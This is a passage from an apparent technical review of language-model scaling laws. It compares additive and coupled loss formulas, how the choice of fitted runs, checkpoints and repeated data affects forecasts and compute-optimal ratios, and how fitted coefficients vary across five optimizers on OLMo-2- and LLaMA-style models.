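The errors above are for loss on C4 text. On held-out RedPajama text, the same 1.4-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the law predicted. The prediction was off by 15.4%, the largest error among the tests on text from the models' own training collections. Gadre and colleagues suggest that a model trained on 900 billion tokens has probably seen near-copies of some test passages. If so, the error comes from the test text rather than the form of the law, but they did not check this.

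Forecasts were also poor for text unlike the training data. For models trained on English C4 text, the predicted losses on programming languages were often far off, while the largest error on German text was 7.6%. Runs at 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend of the higher ratios. Gadre and colleagues tuned their settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, and think that tuning at 5 might fix this.

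They also predicted the average error rate over 17 benchmark tasks by first predicting the loss and then converting it. For the 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model, the prediction was within 0.05% of the measured average. This accuracy required an additional run with 1.4 billion parameters, without which the error was 10.6%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse, with an error of 26% on HellaSwag, for example.

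### Good forecasts, wrong optimum

Models trained at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all came close to the lowest loss for their compute, while those trained at 5 were clearly worse. But the same fits that predicted the losses put the best ratio at 3.4 tokens per parameter for C4, 7.4 for RedPajama and 5.9 for RefinedWeb. Gadre and colleagues attribute the conflict to fitting the law only at ratios of 20 and above, and to the tuning at 20.

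The five-run design shows how a law can predict the loss well and still get the optimum wrong. Its split between A and B depends on one run, the 11-million-parameter model at 320 tokens per parameter. If the measured loss of that run were 1% higher or lower, with E, α and the fit at 20 unchanged, the RedPajama optimum would move from about 7.5 to about 5 or 11, while the forecast for the 1.4-billion-parameter target would move by only about 0.6%. By the fitted coefficients, the size term accounts for 77% of the reducible loss of a much larger model at 640, so an error in B has little effect there. The optimum depends on B/A raised to the power 1/α, and 1/α is nearly 4 in this fit, so any error in B/A is amplified.

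For the same reason, the loss is easier to forecast at higher ratios than at lower ones. Above the optimum, the data term shrinks and the loss approaches a limit set by model size. Below the optimum, the data term dominates, and over-trained runs provide little information about it. Videau and colleagues also find that the additive law's errors grow systematically when model size and data are far out of balance, which raises doubts about its form as well as its coefficients.

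### Changing which ratios go into the fit

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of runs matters by refitting the additive law to subsets of three collections: the recovered Chinchilla runs, the runs from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) (5 million to 901 million parameters), and their own runs (12 million to 1 billion parameters). One fit used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and another only runs with at least 22, so both excluded the customary ratio of 20.

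For budgets above 10^22 operations, the first fit gave an optimum below 18 tokens per parameter and the second gave one above 22, so each result supported the range that the researchers had chosen. These optima also depend on extrapolated exponents, because 10^22 operations is about 80 times the compute of the largest of Li and colleagues' own runs.

Gadre and colleagues' fits erred in the other direction, with a best ratio well below the range of the data. They forced the exponents to be equal, which keeps the best ratio the same at every compute budget. Li and colleagues let the exponents differ, so a small error in either one makes the best ratio drift as the budget changes. A restricted range therefore doesn't bias the estimated best ratio in a predictable direction.

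If all the runs lie on one side of the optimal ratio, the fit has to locate the optimum from the curvature of the loss. For example, with α = 0.35 and runs between 40 and 160 tokens per parameter, laws with optima at 10 and 20 can be scaled to agree within 1.4% of the reducible loss over that whole range. For a loss like that of the 1-billion-parameter example, this is about 0.4% of the total, close to the variation between repeated runs. Letting E and α vary as well would bring the two laws even closer.

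Removing all models above about 100 million parameters also caused a major shift in the predicted optimum, as did the choice of learning rate. Training every size at the learning rate that suited the largest models gave a different law from using the rate that suited the smallest.

Li and colleagues recommend a range of ratios wide enough to include the optimum at each compute budget. This is a stricter requirement than separating A from B. Runs at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter separate A from B well, but both are above an optimum of 10. A developer who only wants to forecast the loss of an over-trained model may not need lower ratios, but one who wants to find the best ratio needs runs on both sides of it.

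### Checkpoints as extra ratios

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens passes through every ratio up to 200, so its checkpoints could also provide the losses at 20, 40 and 100. For a ladder with those four ratios, such as OLMo's, training each size once to 200 would take 44% less compute than training it separately for each ratio. Checkpoints can't provide losses at ratios higher than the one where the run ended.

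Choshen and colleagues tested this on published model families by fitting the additive law to different portions of each training run and predicting the loss of the largest model. Fits that used only the end of training had clearly larger errors than fits that included earlier checkpoints. Including the very beginning of training often made the fits worse, since the loss can spike or rise at that stage. For OPT (a family of models from Meta) and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Leaving out fewer tokens gave noisier results, and leaving out more made little difference.

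A fixed token cutoff removes different ratios at different model sizes. Dropping the first 10 billion tokens removes ratios up to 10 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but up to 100 for a model with 100 million. Dropping the first 10% of each run instead leaves every model size with a tenfold range of ratios.

The target model's final loss can also be forecast from its own earlier checkpoints. If every point comes from one model size, the size term is a constant that merges with E, and the fit only has to extrapolate in tokens. Choshen and colleagues found that this gives reliable estimates, but may need up to 30% of the full run. Since the parameter count is fixed, forecasting from 30% of the run means extrapolating the token-to-parameter ratio by a factor of about three.

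### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

The main objection to using checkpoints is that a run measured partway through its learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than a finished run of the same length. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this objection against the Kaplan fits. Treating the two kinds of run as the same makes the fit overestimate the loss at low ratios, and the fitted benefit of more data may include the drop in loss at the end of the schedule.

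Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the schedule and suggest that this may be why the beginning of training fits badly. Their test also favored checkpoints somewhat, because they measured the error over several later checkpoints of the largest model, not only on its final loss. Errors of 4% to 10% are too large to reveal a 1% distortion from the schedule, which is enough to move the fitted optimum considerably.

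Li and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether adding checkpoints to the fit improves the estimate of the optimum. They first included all checkpoints, then left out those from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. Adding checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and brought them closer to the 2022 Chinchilla law, but the effect depended on other choices in the procedure. Closeness to that law is weak support because its published coefficients came from a search that stopped too early. The two studies are compatible, because checkpoints can improve predictions of the loss without locating its minimum more accurately.

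One way to avoid the problem is to train with a constant learning rate, which makes every checkpoint a finished run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reports that the compute saved by using a constant rate instead of a cosine schedule roughly offset the compute used in its search over training settings. However, a constant rate gives higher losses than a schedule with a final decay, so the fit describes a recipe that few developers would use for a large model. Merrill and colleagues' method of branching off copies uses a little more compute, but it gives finished losses at every ratio.

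A third approach, used in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), is to make the whole learning-rate schedule an input to the law instead of only the number of steps. The researchers fitted their law to the loss curve of a 1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model under one schedule and used it to predict the curve under another, which holds the rate steady before lowering it. They also tested the law on a 100-million-parameter LLaMA-style model at four run lengths, from 17,000 to 134,000 steps.

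Under the trajectory law in *Universal scaling law*, checkpoints taken at the same fraction of training have Φ times the reducible loss of finished runs, and their floor is E + (Φ − 1)(E − L₀), where L₀ is the loss offset. If Φ is 1.2 and E is 0.1 nats above L₀, the floor rises by 0.02 nats. Such checkpoints can therefore help determine the exponent, but a developer who wants A, B and the best ratio has to correct the checkpoints' losses first or use finished runs.

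## What errors across ratios show about the form of the law

The additive law can have the wrong form even when it forecasts a loss to within 1%, as it did from the five small runs of Gadre and colleagues. A wrong formula leaves a pattern in the errors, unlike noise, which scatters them around zero. For the additive law, that pattern is a saddle, which appears when the benefit of more text depends on model size.

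### The saddle

Under the additive law, a given increase in model size lowers the loss by the same amount at every token count. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of size changes with data, is therefore zero everywhere. The same holds for any law that adds a function of N to a function of D.

Suppose the true loss also contains an interaction, −c·x·y, where c is positive and x and y are ln N and ln D measured from the middle of the grid. The additive law can't reproduce this interaction because its size term depends only on x and its data term only on y. Its errors (prediction minus measurement) are therefore close to +c·x·y. The prediction is too high where model size and token count are both large or both small, and too low where one is large and the other small. The errors are close to zero in the middle of the grid, so the fit can look good on most runs.

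The largest public grid for testing this comes from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at the Chinese company StepFun, separate from the team behind *(Mis)Fitting*. The StepFun team trained about 1,000 models using roughly 3 million GPU-hours. Their main grid, called Farseer after the law they proposed, has 404 combinations of model size (100 million to 6.4 billion parameters) and token count (1 billion to 512 billion).

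Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same model size whose token counts differed by a factor of √2. In an additive law, the drop in loss between two such runs depends only on the token count D, but in their runs it also varied systematically with the model size N.

Videau and colleagues, at Meta, estimated the mixed derivative from the same runs. Around each point they fitted a small polynomial surface to the nearest runs and took the coefficient of the product term. The mixed derivative was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so a larger model gained more from extra text. Its magnitude shrank roughly as N^−1.1 and D^−1.1. The first derivatives barely show this interaction, since the benefit of size varied with D only as D^0.13 and the benefit of data varied with N only as N^0.07.

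Second derivatives amplify noise, and this estimate also depends on the number of neighboring runs and the degree of the polynomial. The errors of the fitted additive law are easier to trust. They form a saddle and reach several percent at the corners where N and D are most unbalanced.

### One more exponent

Videau and colleagues proposed a coupled law with one extra coefficient in August 2026:

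L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This formula, called the Skaling law, reduces to the additive law when k = 1 and to the Kaplan formula when E = 0, β = 1 and k ≈ 0.095.

To see how k couples size and data, write u for the sum in brackets. The derivative with respect to model size is

∂L/∂N = −k × αA/N^(α+1) × u^(k−1)

More data makes u smaller. If k is below 1, the exponent k − 1 is negative, so u^(k−1) gets larger and extra parameters lower the loss by more. Differentiating again, with respect to D, gives

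∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1) × u^(k−2) × αA/N^(α+1) × βB/D^(β+1)

Every factor is positive except k − 1, so the mixed derivative is negative whenever k is between 0 and 1.

Another way to read the law is as a compromise between a sum and a maximum. Let S = (A/N^α)^k be the reducible loss with unlimited data, and G = (B/D^β)^k the reducible loss with unlimited size. Then

L − E = (S^(1/k) + G^(1/k))^k

With k = 1, the total is the sum of the two losses. As k approaches 0, it approaches the larger loss. With k = 0.41, the value for the Farseer grid, two equal losses combine to 1.33 times either one instead of 2 times. If G is four times S, the smaller loss adds just over 1% to the larger, compared with 25% under the additive law. A model with far too little text therefore gains almost nothing from more parameters.

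Videau and colleagues also trained a grid of their own, SK-Grid, with 134 runs of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics. The coefficients they published for it give these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Additive law | Coupled law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 10 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 0.2 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
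| 0.2 billion | 200 billion | 1,000 | 2.73 | 2.80 |
| 2 billion | 2 billion | 1 | 3.02 | 3.22 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| 2 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.32 | 2.25 |

Under the coupled law, going from 2 billion to 20 billion training tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.47 nats for the small model and 0.65 nats for the large one. Under the additive law, the drop is 0.47 nats for both. The additive law predicts a lower loss than the coupled law at 1 and 1,000 tokens per parameter, and a higher loss for the large model on 200 billion tokens, as expected from the saddle.

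A simpler idea would be to keep the additive law and add a product term, G/(N^μ D^ν), where G is now a fitted coefficient. A negative mixed derivative requires a negative G, which makes the product term rise towards zero as N grows. In the measured surface μ is only about 0.1, so this rise fades more slowly than the benefit from the size term. For a large enough model on little text, the formula would predict that adding parameters increases the loss. In the coupled law, the loss always falls as N or D grows, as long as k is positive.

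### Errors by ratio

On the Farseer grid the fitted k was 0.41, and on SK-Grid it was 0.31. Fits to the cheapest runs of each grid gave 0.45 and 0.31. Videau and colleagues then tested whether the coupled law could predict expensive runs from cheap ones. They took 14 token-to-parameter ratios from the Farseer grid and set aside the eight runs with the most compute at each, 112 in all. They fitted each law once to the remaining runs at all ratios together. For comparison, they also fitted a separate power law in compute at each ratio. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the loss:

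| Law | 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter | 10 to 40 | 56 to 158 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Separate power law per ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |
| Farseer law | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Coupled law | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |

Only the separate power laws beat the coupled law, and only in the middle band. The additive law was worst at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, even though developers trust it most in that range. The saddle may explain this, because the runs that use the most compute at moderate ratios have both many parameters and many tokens, where the additive prediction is too high. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) likewise found that an additive fit to the Farseer grid overestimated the loss of seven larger runs. An additive fit can thus have small errors near the compute-optimal ratio at the scale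 of the fitted runs but large errors at the same ratio at larger scales.

The test isn't fully independent because the Farseer runs also suggested the form of the law. SK-Grid provides a second check, though the same team trained it.

### The L-shaped grid

In a square grid of model sizes and token counts, the largest models with the longest runs take most of the compute. Videau and colleagues suggest leaving out that corner and the middle of the grid. They train the smallest models at every token count and every model size at the smallest token counts, which makes an L on a plot of model size N against token count D. The first arm shows how loss falls with data because the size term hardly changes along it, and the second shows how loss falls with size because the data term hardly changes.

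The next table compares fits to the full grids with fits to the L-shaped ones. "Both" means runs with more parameters and more tokens than any run in the fit. There are only seven of these for Farseer and three for SK-Grid.

| Runs in the fit | Law | Inside the grid | Larger models | More tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full | Additive | 0.77% | 1.48% | 1.98% | 2.46% |
| Farseer, full | Coupled | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.88% | 2.31% |
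| Farseer, L | Additive | 2.51% | 4.32% | 3.29% | 9.82% |
| Farseer, L | Coupled | 0.85% | 0.89% | 1.35% | 1.51% |
| SK-Grid, full | Additive | 0.81% | 0.83% | 1.44% | 5.17% |
| SK-Grid, full | Coupled | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.58% | 0.70% |
| SK-Grid, L | Additive | 2.19% | 6.09% | 3.63% | 14.63% |
| SK-Grid, L | Coupled | 0.33% | 0.77% | 0.55% | 1.15% |

The coupled law fitted to the L-shaped runs predicted about as well as the additive law fitted to the full grid, and often better. The L-shaped runs used about a tenth of the full grid's compute on Farseer and about a fifth on SK-Grid.

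The L design only works if the formula is right. No run in the L has both a large model and a lot of text, so predictions for that region depend entirely on how the law combines the two arms. The additive law combined them badly, with an error of almost 15% on the three largest SK-Grid runs. A developer who used the L with a wrong formula could not tell from the fit that it was wrong, so a few runs between the arms would be worthwhile.

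The far runs on Farseer also show how little one can conclude from seven runs. On those far runs, the coupled law had a lower error when fitted to the L (1.51%) than when fitted to all the runs (2.31%), and on the full grid it was hardly better than the additive law.

### The floor and the exponent k

The coupled fits give a much lower irreducible loss E than the additive ones, 0.03 instead of 0.45 on the Farseer grid and 1.14 instead of 1.75 on SK-Grid. Videau and colleagues point out that k and E trade off against each other, so they don't conclude that text has almost no irreducible loss.

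When one term dominates the sum, the reducible loss falls as N^(−kα) or D^(−kβ). On SK-Grid these exponents are about 0.23 and 0.20, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 in the additive fit. None of the runs came close to the floor, so a low floor with a small exponent fits about as well as a high floor with a large one, as with the compute laws for Cerebras-GPT and MAI-Base-2. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both SK-Grid fits give a total loss of about 2.64 nats, but the reducible part is 0.89 in one and 1.50 in the other. Converting an error into a share of the reducible loss is therefore a useful check within one law, but it can't settle a comparison between laws with different floors.

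The choice between the additive and coupled laws affects long extrapolations. At 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, roughly 1,200 times the compute of the largest SK-Grid run, the additive law predicts a loss of 1.95 and the coupled law predicts 1.72.

Some of the additive law's errors also arise because the data determine E poorly. Videau and colleagues removed E from the fit by fitting the difference in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels. In each pair, one run had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. They then set E to the median of the residuals. On the Farseer far runs, this cut the additive law's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the coupled law's error under either procedure. On SK-Grid the error only fell from 5.17% to 3.67%, and on Farseer runs with more tokens it rose from 1.98% to 2.61%. The usual fitting method therefore explains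 part of the additive law's disadvantage, but the coupled law still had lower error in most of the other tests.

### Opposite advice on the best ratio

Raising the sum to a power k changes the loss at every point on a fixed compute budget but doesn't move the minimum, because a smaller sum always gives a smaller loss. The coupled law therefore has the same formula for the compute-optimal ratio as the additive law. The fitted coefficients differ, though, so the two laws give different optimal ratios.

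On the Farseer grid, α was smaller than β (0.32 and 0.39), so the best ratio falls as compute grows, in proportion to C^−0.11. Under the additive fit, it rises very slowly, as C^0.03. Videau and colleagues checked the trend without assuming a formula. At the best ratio, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss as much as using 1% more tokens, so they estimated both slopes from the data and looked for the points where the slopes were equal. Two different estimators gave C^−0.14 and C^−0.15. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive law recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled law and the two estimates recommend 20 to 40. That budget is almost 5,000 times the largest run in the grid, so neither recommendation is very reliable.

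On SK-Grid, by contrast, α (0.73) was larger than β (0.63), so the best token-to-parameter ratio rises by nearly 20% for each tenfold increase in compute. The direction of this drift therefore depends on the training text and recipe, and a negative mixed derivative doesn't determine it.

Li and colleagues drew a third conclusion from the Farseer runs, that the best token-to-parameter ratio under their law rises steadily with compute. They note that this matches the ratios of recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. But developers often over-train on purpose, so their choices are poor evidence about which ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget.

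### The Farseer law

Li and colleagues couple size and data by letting the coefficients of the data term vary with model size:

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^(β(N))

Each of the three functions has the form e^(aN^p + b), with its own a, p and b, for nine coefficients in total. In the published fit, the data exponent β(N) is about 0.46 for a model of 100 million parameters, 0.31 for 1 billion and 0.19 for 10 billion. Doubling the data therefore shrinks the data term by a smaller fraction in larger models, although the term itself may be larger.

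The law is fitted in stages. At a fixed model size, subtracting the losses at neighboring token counts removes U(N). The differences fall on a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope and intercept give β(N) and B(N) for that size. Smooth curves are then fitted through these values across model sizes. Finally, the data term is subtracted from the measured losses, and the remainder is fitted as U(N).

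For six runs outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law. The paper describes this as reducing the error "by 433%", but 433% is roughly how much higher the additive law's error was. The reduction was about 81%.

Other teams have had mixed results with the Farseer law. Videau and colleagues refitted it to its own grid and got an error of 2.43% on the seven far runs, with a standard deviation of 1.93 across repeated fits. On runs with more tokens the error was 4.13%, twice that of the additive law. They tried several search methods, including the staged one, but none gave clearly better predictions. Bryant and Liu came closer to the original result using 50 starting points for each search. On the tenth of the Farseer runs with the most compute, their typical errors were about 0.7%, compared with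 2.2% for the additive law. On three of the four other public language-model grids, the Farseer law's errors were at least 3.7%, and on two of those it was no better than the additive law.

The difference between the two refits suggests that the nine coefficients are hard to find, because they sit inside nested exponentials and the search often ends in a poor local minimum. A developer fitting the law to a new grid would face the same difficulty, particularly if the grid is L-shaped or scattered, because the staged method would then have too few neighboring token counts to subtract.

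### A law with a ceiling

Bryant and Liu propose another coupled law, which also covers text that the model sees more than once:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here T is the number of training tokens including repeats, and D is the number excluding them. L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 10.8 nats for 50,257 tokens. The first two terms of h have the same meaning as in the additive law. The third is an overfitting term, which grows with model size and shrinks as D grows. It implies that for a fixed D, increasing model size eventually raises the loss, even with unlimited compute.

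Like the Skaling law with k below 1, this law has a negative mixed derivative, partly because the fraction h/(1 + h) flattens as h grows, which has the same effect as a power below 1. The overfitting term also has a negative mixed derivative, because more text removes a penalty that falls mostly on large models. The sign of the measured interaction is therefore not enough to determine its cause, which could be how the two limits combine or large models memorizing text. Bryant and Liu suggest such memorization can happen even in a single pass.

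Bryant and Liu fitted the law to five public language-model grids and four smaller experiments of their own. In separate tests, they predicted the runs with the most compute and the runs with the most data. The law had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the Farseer grid, its errors were 0.5% for the runs with the most compute and 0.7% for those with the most data. No one has compared it directly with the Skaling law, because Bryant and Liu did not include the Skaling law and Videau and colleagues tested only the additive and Farseer laws.

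### Replacing the formula with a network

In January 2026, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* proposed replacing the formula with a small three-layer neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D. On 240 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, with a random fifth held out each time, the network nearly halved the additive law's mean squared error on the held-out runs. Kernel regression, which averages over nearby runs, did about as well. Separate power laws in D for each model size had about a sixth of the additive law's error, but many more coefficients.

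This shows that the Chinchilla losses contain structure that the additive law misses. However, the test runs were chosen at random and lie among the runs used for fitting, so the test measures interpolation. Nothing ensures that a flexible network will continue the trend correctly for runs larger than any in the data. The network also leads to almost the same scaling advice as the additive law. Its compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.48 and its token count as C^0.50, while the additive fit gives C^0.51 and C^0.49.

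Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to read the full list of training settings and predict how far a run's loss would be from the additive law's prediction. They trained it on 3,225 runs of models below 430 million parameters, and it still gave useful forecasts for larger models in runs with up to ten times as much compute as any in the training set. Its errors were over 40% lower than the additive law's on one public collection of runs and over 20% lower on another. Keeping the additive law as a baseline improved the extrapolation.

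### Other things that bend the curve

The interaction is much weaker in some data. Videau and colleagues found k = 0.77 on the Chinchilla runs. On a Farseer grid trained on code, they found 0.77 with all the runs and 0.90 with the L-shaped ones. These values imply an interaction of the same sign, but the coupled law had little advantage over the additive law. Its error was 1.28% against 1.16% for the largest Chinchilla model, and 0.51% against 0.63% for the longest runs. Bryant and Liu's law, however, cut the error on the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute from 2.3% to 0.8%. They predicted a different set of runs and used more coefficients, so the strength of the interaction in the Chinchilla data remains unclear.

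Poor tuning can produce a saddle too. Suppose the training settings suit moderate ratios but add loss at extreme ones, in proportion to the squared difference between ln(D/N) and its best value. Expanding the square gives terms in ln N alone, terms in ln D alone and a product, −2 × ln N × ln D. The additive law can absorb most of the first two, but the product is the kind of interaction that the coupled law fits with a k below 1. But if a fault depends only on the number of tokens, such as a warmup that is too long for short runs, the data term would absorb most of its effect.

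This is a real possibility for both large grids, since they keep weight decay at 0.1 for every run, while Bergsma and colleagues found that the best setting changes with the ratio. The effect they measured at 200 tokens per parameter was only about 0.2% of the loss, too small to explain errors of several percent, though it could be larger at more extreme ratios. Videau and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each SK-Grid run by a rule based on model size and token count. They warn that poor tuning could also hide an interaction, and think that different tuning policies partly explain why k varies between datasets. The results of Zhang and colleagues also support this view. Any law in N and D alone predicts the same loss for all runs of the same size and length, whatever their settings, so its accuracy depends on how well the runs used to fit it were tuned.

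Repeated text is another source of curvature, because small models at very high ratios may exhaust the available text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much repeated tokens are worth. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters with the Olmo 3 architecture on up to 30 billion different tokens, and on up to 120 billion repeated ones. They replaced D in the additive law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated tokens and η is the value of one repeated token relative to a new one:

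η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R)), with r = D′/D

When r is small, η is close to 1. As the number of passes grows, the repeated text adds at most R times the value of the original text. R falls as the model gets larger and as the ratio of unique tokens to parameters rises. With the fitted coefficients, a text with 20 tokens per parameter is worth at most about 11 times its length to a model of 60 million parameters, and about 5 times its length to one of 600 million. At 80 tokens per parameter, the limit for the larger model is about 3 times the text's length.

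How repetition affects the saddle depends on the grid. If compute limits the length of each run, only the small models repeat text. The extra loss then falls in the corner of the grid with few parameters and many tokens, and looks like a negative interaction. If every model size repeats text, the effect goes the other way, since repeated tokens help larger models less. Repetition does not explain the Farseer results. Of the five public grids that Bryant and Liu used, only one, from a study of repeated data, contains runs with more than one pass over the data.

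### A model in which the data term depends on size

Theory also gives a reason to expect coupling. Volkova and colleagues analyzed gradient descent on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss with infinitely many directions, some steep and some nearly flat. A model of size d can move only in the d steepest directions. Let λ be a direction's curvature times the step size. Each step multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by 1 − λ, so t steps multiply the loss from that direction by (1 − λ)^(2t). Steep directions converge first, and after t steps the ones that have not converged are roughly those with λ below 1/t.

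The total loss has three parts, like the additive law. The first is irreducible. The second comes from the directions that the model doesn't have, and is proportional to λ_d^ω, where λ_d is the curvature of the flattest direction available to it and ω depends on how much of the loss lies in flat directions. The third comes from unfinished directions and plays the part of the data term. It behaves in two ways:

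- While t × λ_d is below 1, the model still has directions that it has barely begun to learn, and the third part falls as a power law, t^−ω, apart from logarithmic factors.
- Once t × λ_d is above 1, the model has made progress in every direction it has. The third part then falls exponentially, as e^(−2tλ_d).

If the curvature of the i-th direction falls as i^−a, the power-law phase lasts for a number of steps proportional to d^a, so it lasts longer for larger models. A single term B/D^β with the same coefficients for every model size can't describe both this phase and the one that follows.

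Volkova and colleagues present this analysis as support for the additive form. It resembles that form when training is short for the model's size, but the exact sum behind it also contains an interaction between size and training length. Adding one more direction, which accounts for an amount c of the loss, lowers the total loss by c × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] after t steps. With λ = 0.001, that is 18% of c after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000. Extra size therefore always reduces the loss more after longer training, which gives the negative mixed derivative that Videau and colleagues measured.

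The model simplifies training by using noiseless gradients, a quadratic loss instead of cross-entropy, and steps instead of tokens. Language models have also shown little evidence so far of the exponential phase it predicts. The small model in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, whereas in the exponential phase its loss would have leveled off quickly at the limit set by its size.

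## One experiment on two families: OLMo-2 and LLaMA

In a February 2026 preprint, Volkova and colleagues ran the same scaling experiment on two model families, one OLMo-2-style and one LLaMA-style. They wanted to know how a scaling law changes with the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. They used the second family to check that their answer didn't depend on one architecture or training text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about optimizers than about whether a curve fitted to one family holds for another.

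### Thirteen sizes, four ratios, five optimizers

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, sets the step for each parameter from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Shampoo rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix using row and column statistics that approximate the curvature of the loss. SOAP applies Adam's rule in the coordinate system that Shampoo finds. Muon replaces the update to each weight matrix with the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, which makes the update equally strong in every direction. Scion adds an explicit limit on the size of the update.

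The two families differ in more than their architecture:

| | OLMo-2 style | LLaMA style |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | After each layer | Before each layer |
| Attention | Groups of three heads share keys and values | Each head has its own |
| Activation function | Squared ReLU | SwiGLU |
| Normalized queries and keys | Yes | No |
| Shared input and output embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Training text | ClimbMix | FineWeb |
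| Model sizes | 7, from 52 million to 1.53 billion parameters | 6, from 47 million to 1.45 billion parameters |
| Blocks | 2 to 25 | 5 to 20 |
| Width divided by number of blocks | 384 (smallest model) to 92 (largest) | 102 to 128 |

The researchers trained every model size with every optimizer at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. A full set would be 260 runs, and the paper reports over 250. They tuned each optimizer's settings on the smallest model of each family, then re-tuned only the learning rate at the larger sizes.

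The last row of the table complicates comparing the size exponent α across the two families. The LLaMA models grow in width and depth together, but the OLMo models with 255, 355 and 526 million parameters all have the same width and differ only in depth, and the smallest OLMo model has just two blocks. If a model's shape affects its loss, the two families could have different values of α even if their architectures scaled equally well.

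### Why the separate fits failed

Volkova and colleagues first fitted the additive law to each optimizer separately. Refitting with one run left out at a time gave these spreads:

| Optimizer | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4,966 ± 4,612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1,084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 1,148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 58 ± 28 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
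| Shampoo | 3,580 ± 4,024 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 2,175 ± 4,723 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

The spread of AdamW's A is almost as large as A itself, and the spread of Shampoo's B is ten times B. The paper doesn't say which family the table describes.

The predicted losses were much more stable than the coefficients. AdamW's error was 1.30 × 10^−5 on the fitted runs and 1.53 × 10^−5 on the left-out ones. If these are mean squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, the quantity being fitted, the typical error is about 0.4% of the loss in both cases.

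The AdamW and Scion fits show the familiar trade-off between coefficients and exponents. AdamW's A is 11 times larger, yet at 270 million parameters the loss with unlimited text, E + A/N^α, is about 2.48 for AdamW and 2.41 for Scion, a difference no larger than the error from rounding the exponents to two decimals. At 100 billion parameters the same formulas give 2.13 and 1.88, so a developer who trusted the separate fits would expect Scion to reach a much lower loss at that size.

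The runs did not determine E, the irreducible loss. E shouldn't depend on the optimizer, but its fitted values range from 1.80 to 2.11 within one model family.

### One curve with two factors per optimizer

Volkova and colleagues therefore fit the five coefficients only once, on the AdamW runs, and keep them for the other optimizers in that family. Each of the others gets two new numbers:

L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

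ρ_N is the size factor. A value of 1.1 would mean that the optimizer gets as much from a model as AdamW gets from one 10% larger. ρ_D is the data factor, and a value of 2 means that each token does the work of two tokens under AdamW. Both factors are 1 for AdamW by definition. Without a reference optimizer the factors would have no fixed value, because any change in ρ_N could be cancelled by a change in A.

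Five separate laws have 25 coefficients, and the shared law has 13. The size term can be written as (Aρ_N^−α)/N^α, and the data term in the same way, so each optimizer in effect still has its own A and B. The only restriction is that all five share α, β and E, the coefficients that made the separate fits unstable.

The fitted factors were:

| Optimizer | ρ_N, OLMo-2 | ρ_D, OLMo-2 | ρ_N, LLaMA | ρ_D, LLaMA |
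|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 ± 0.06 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
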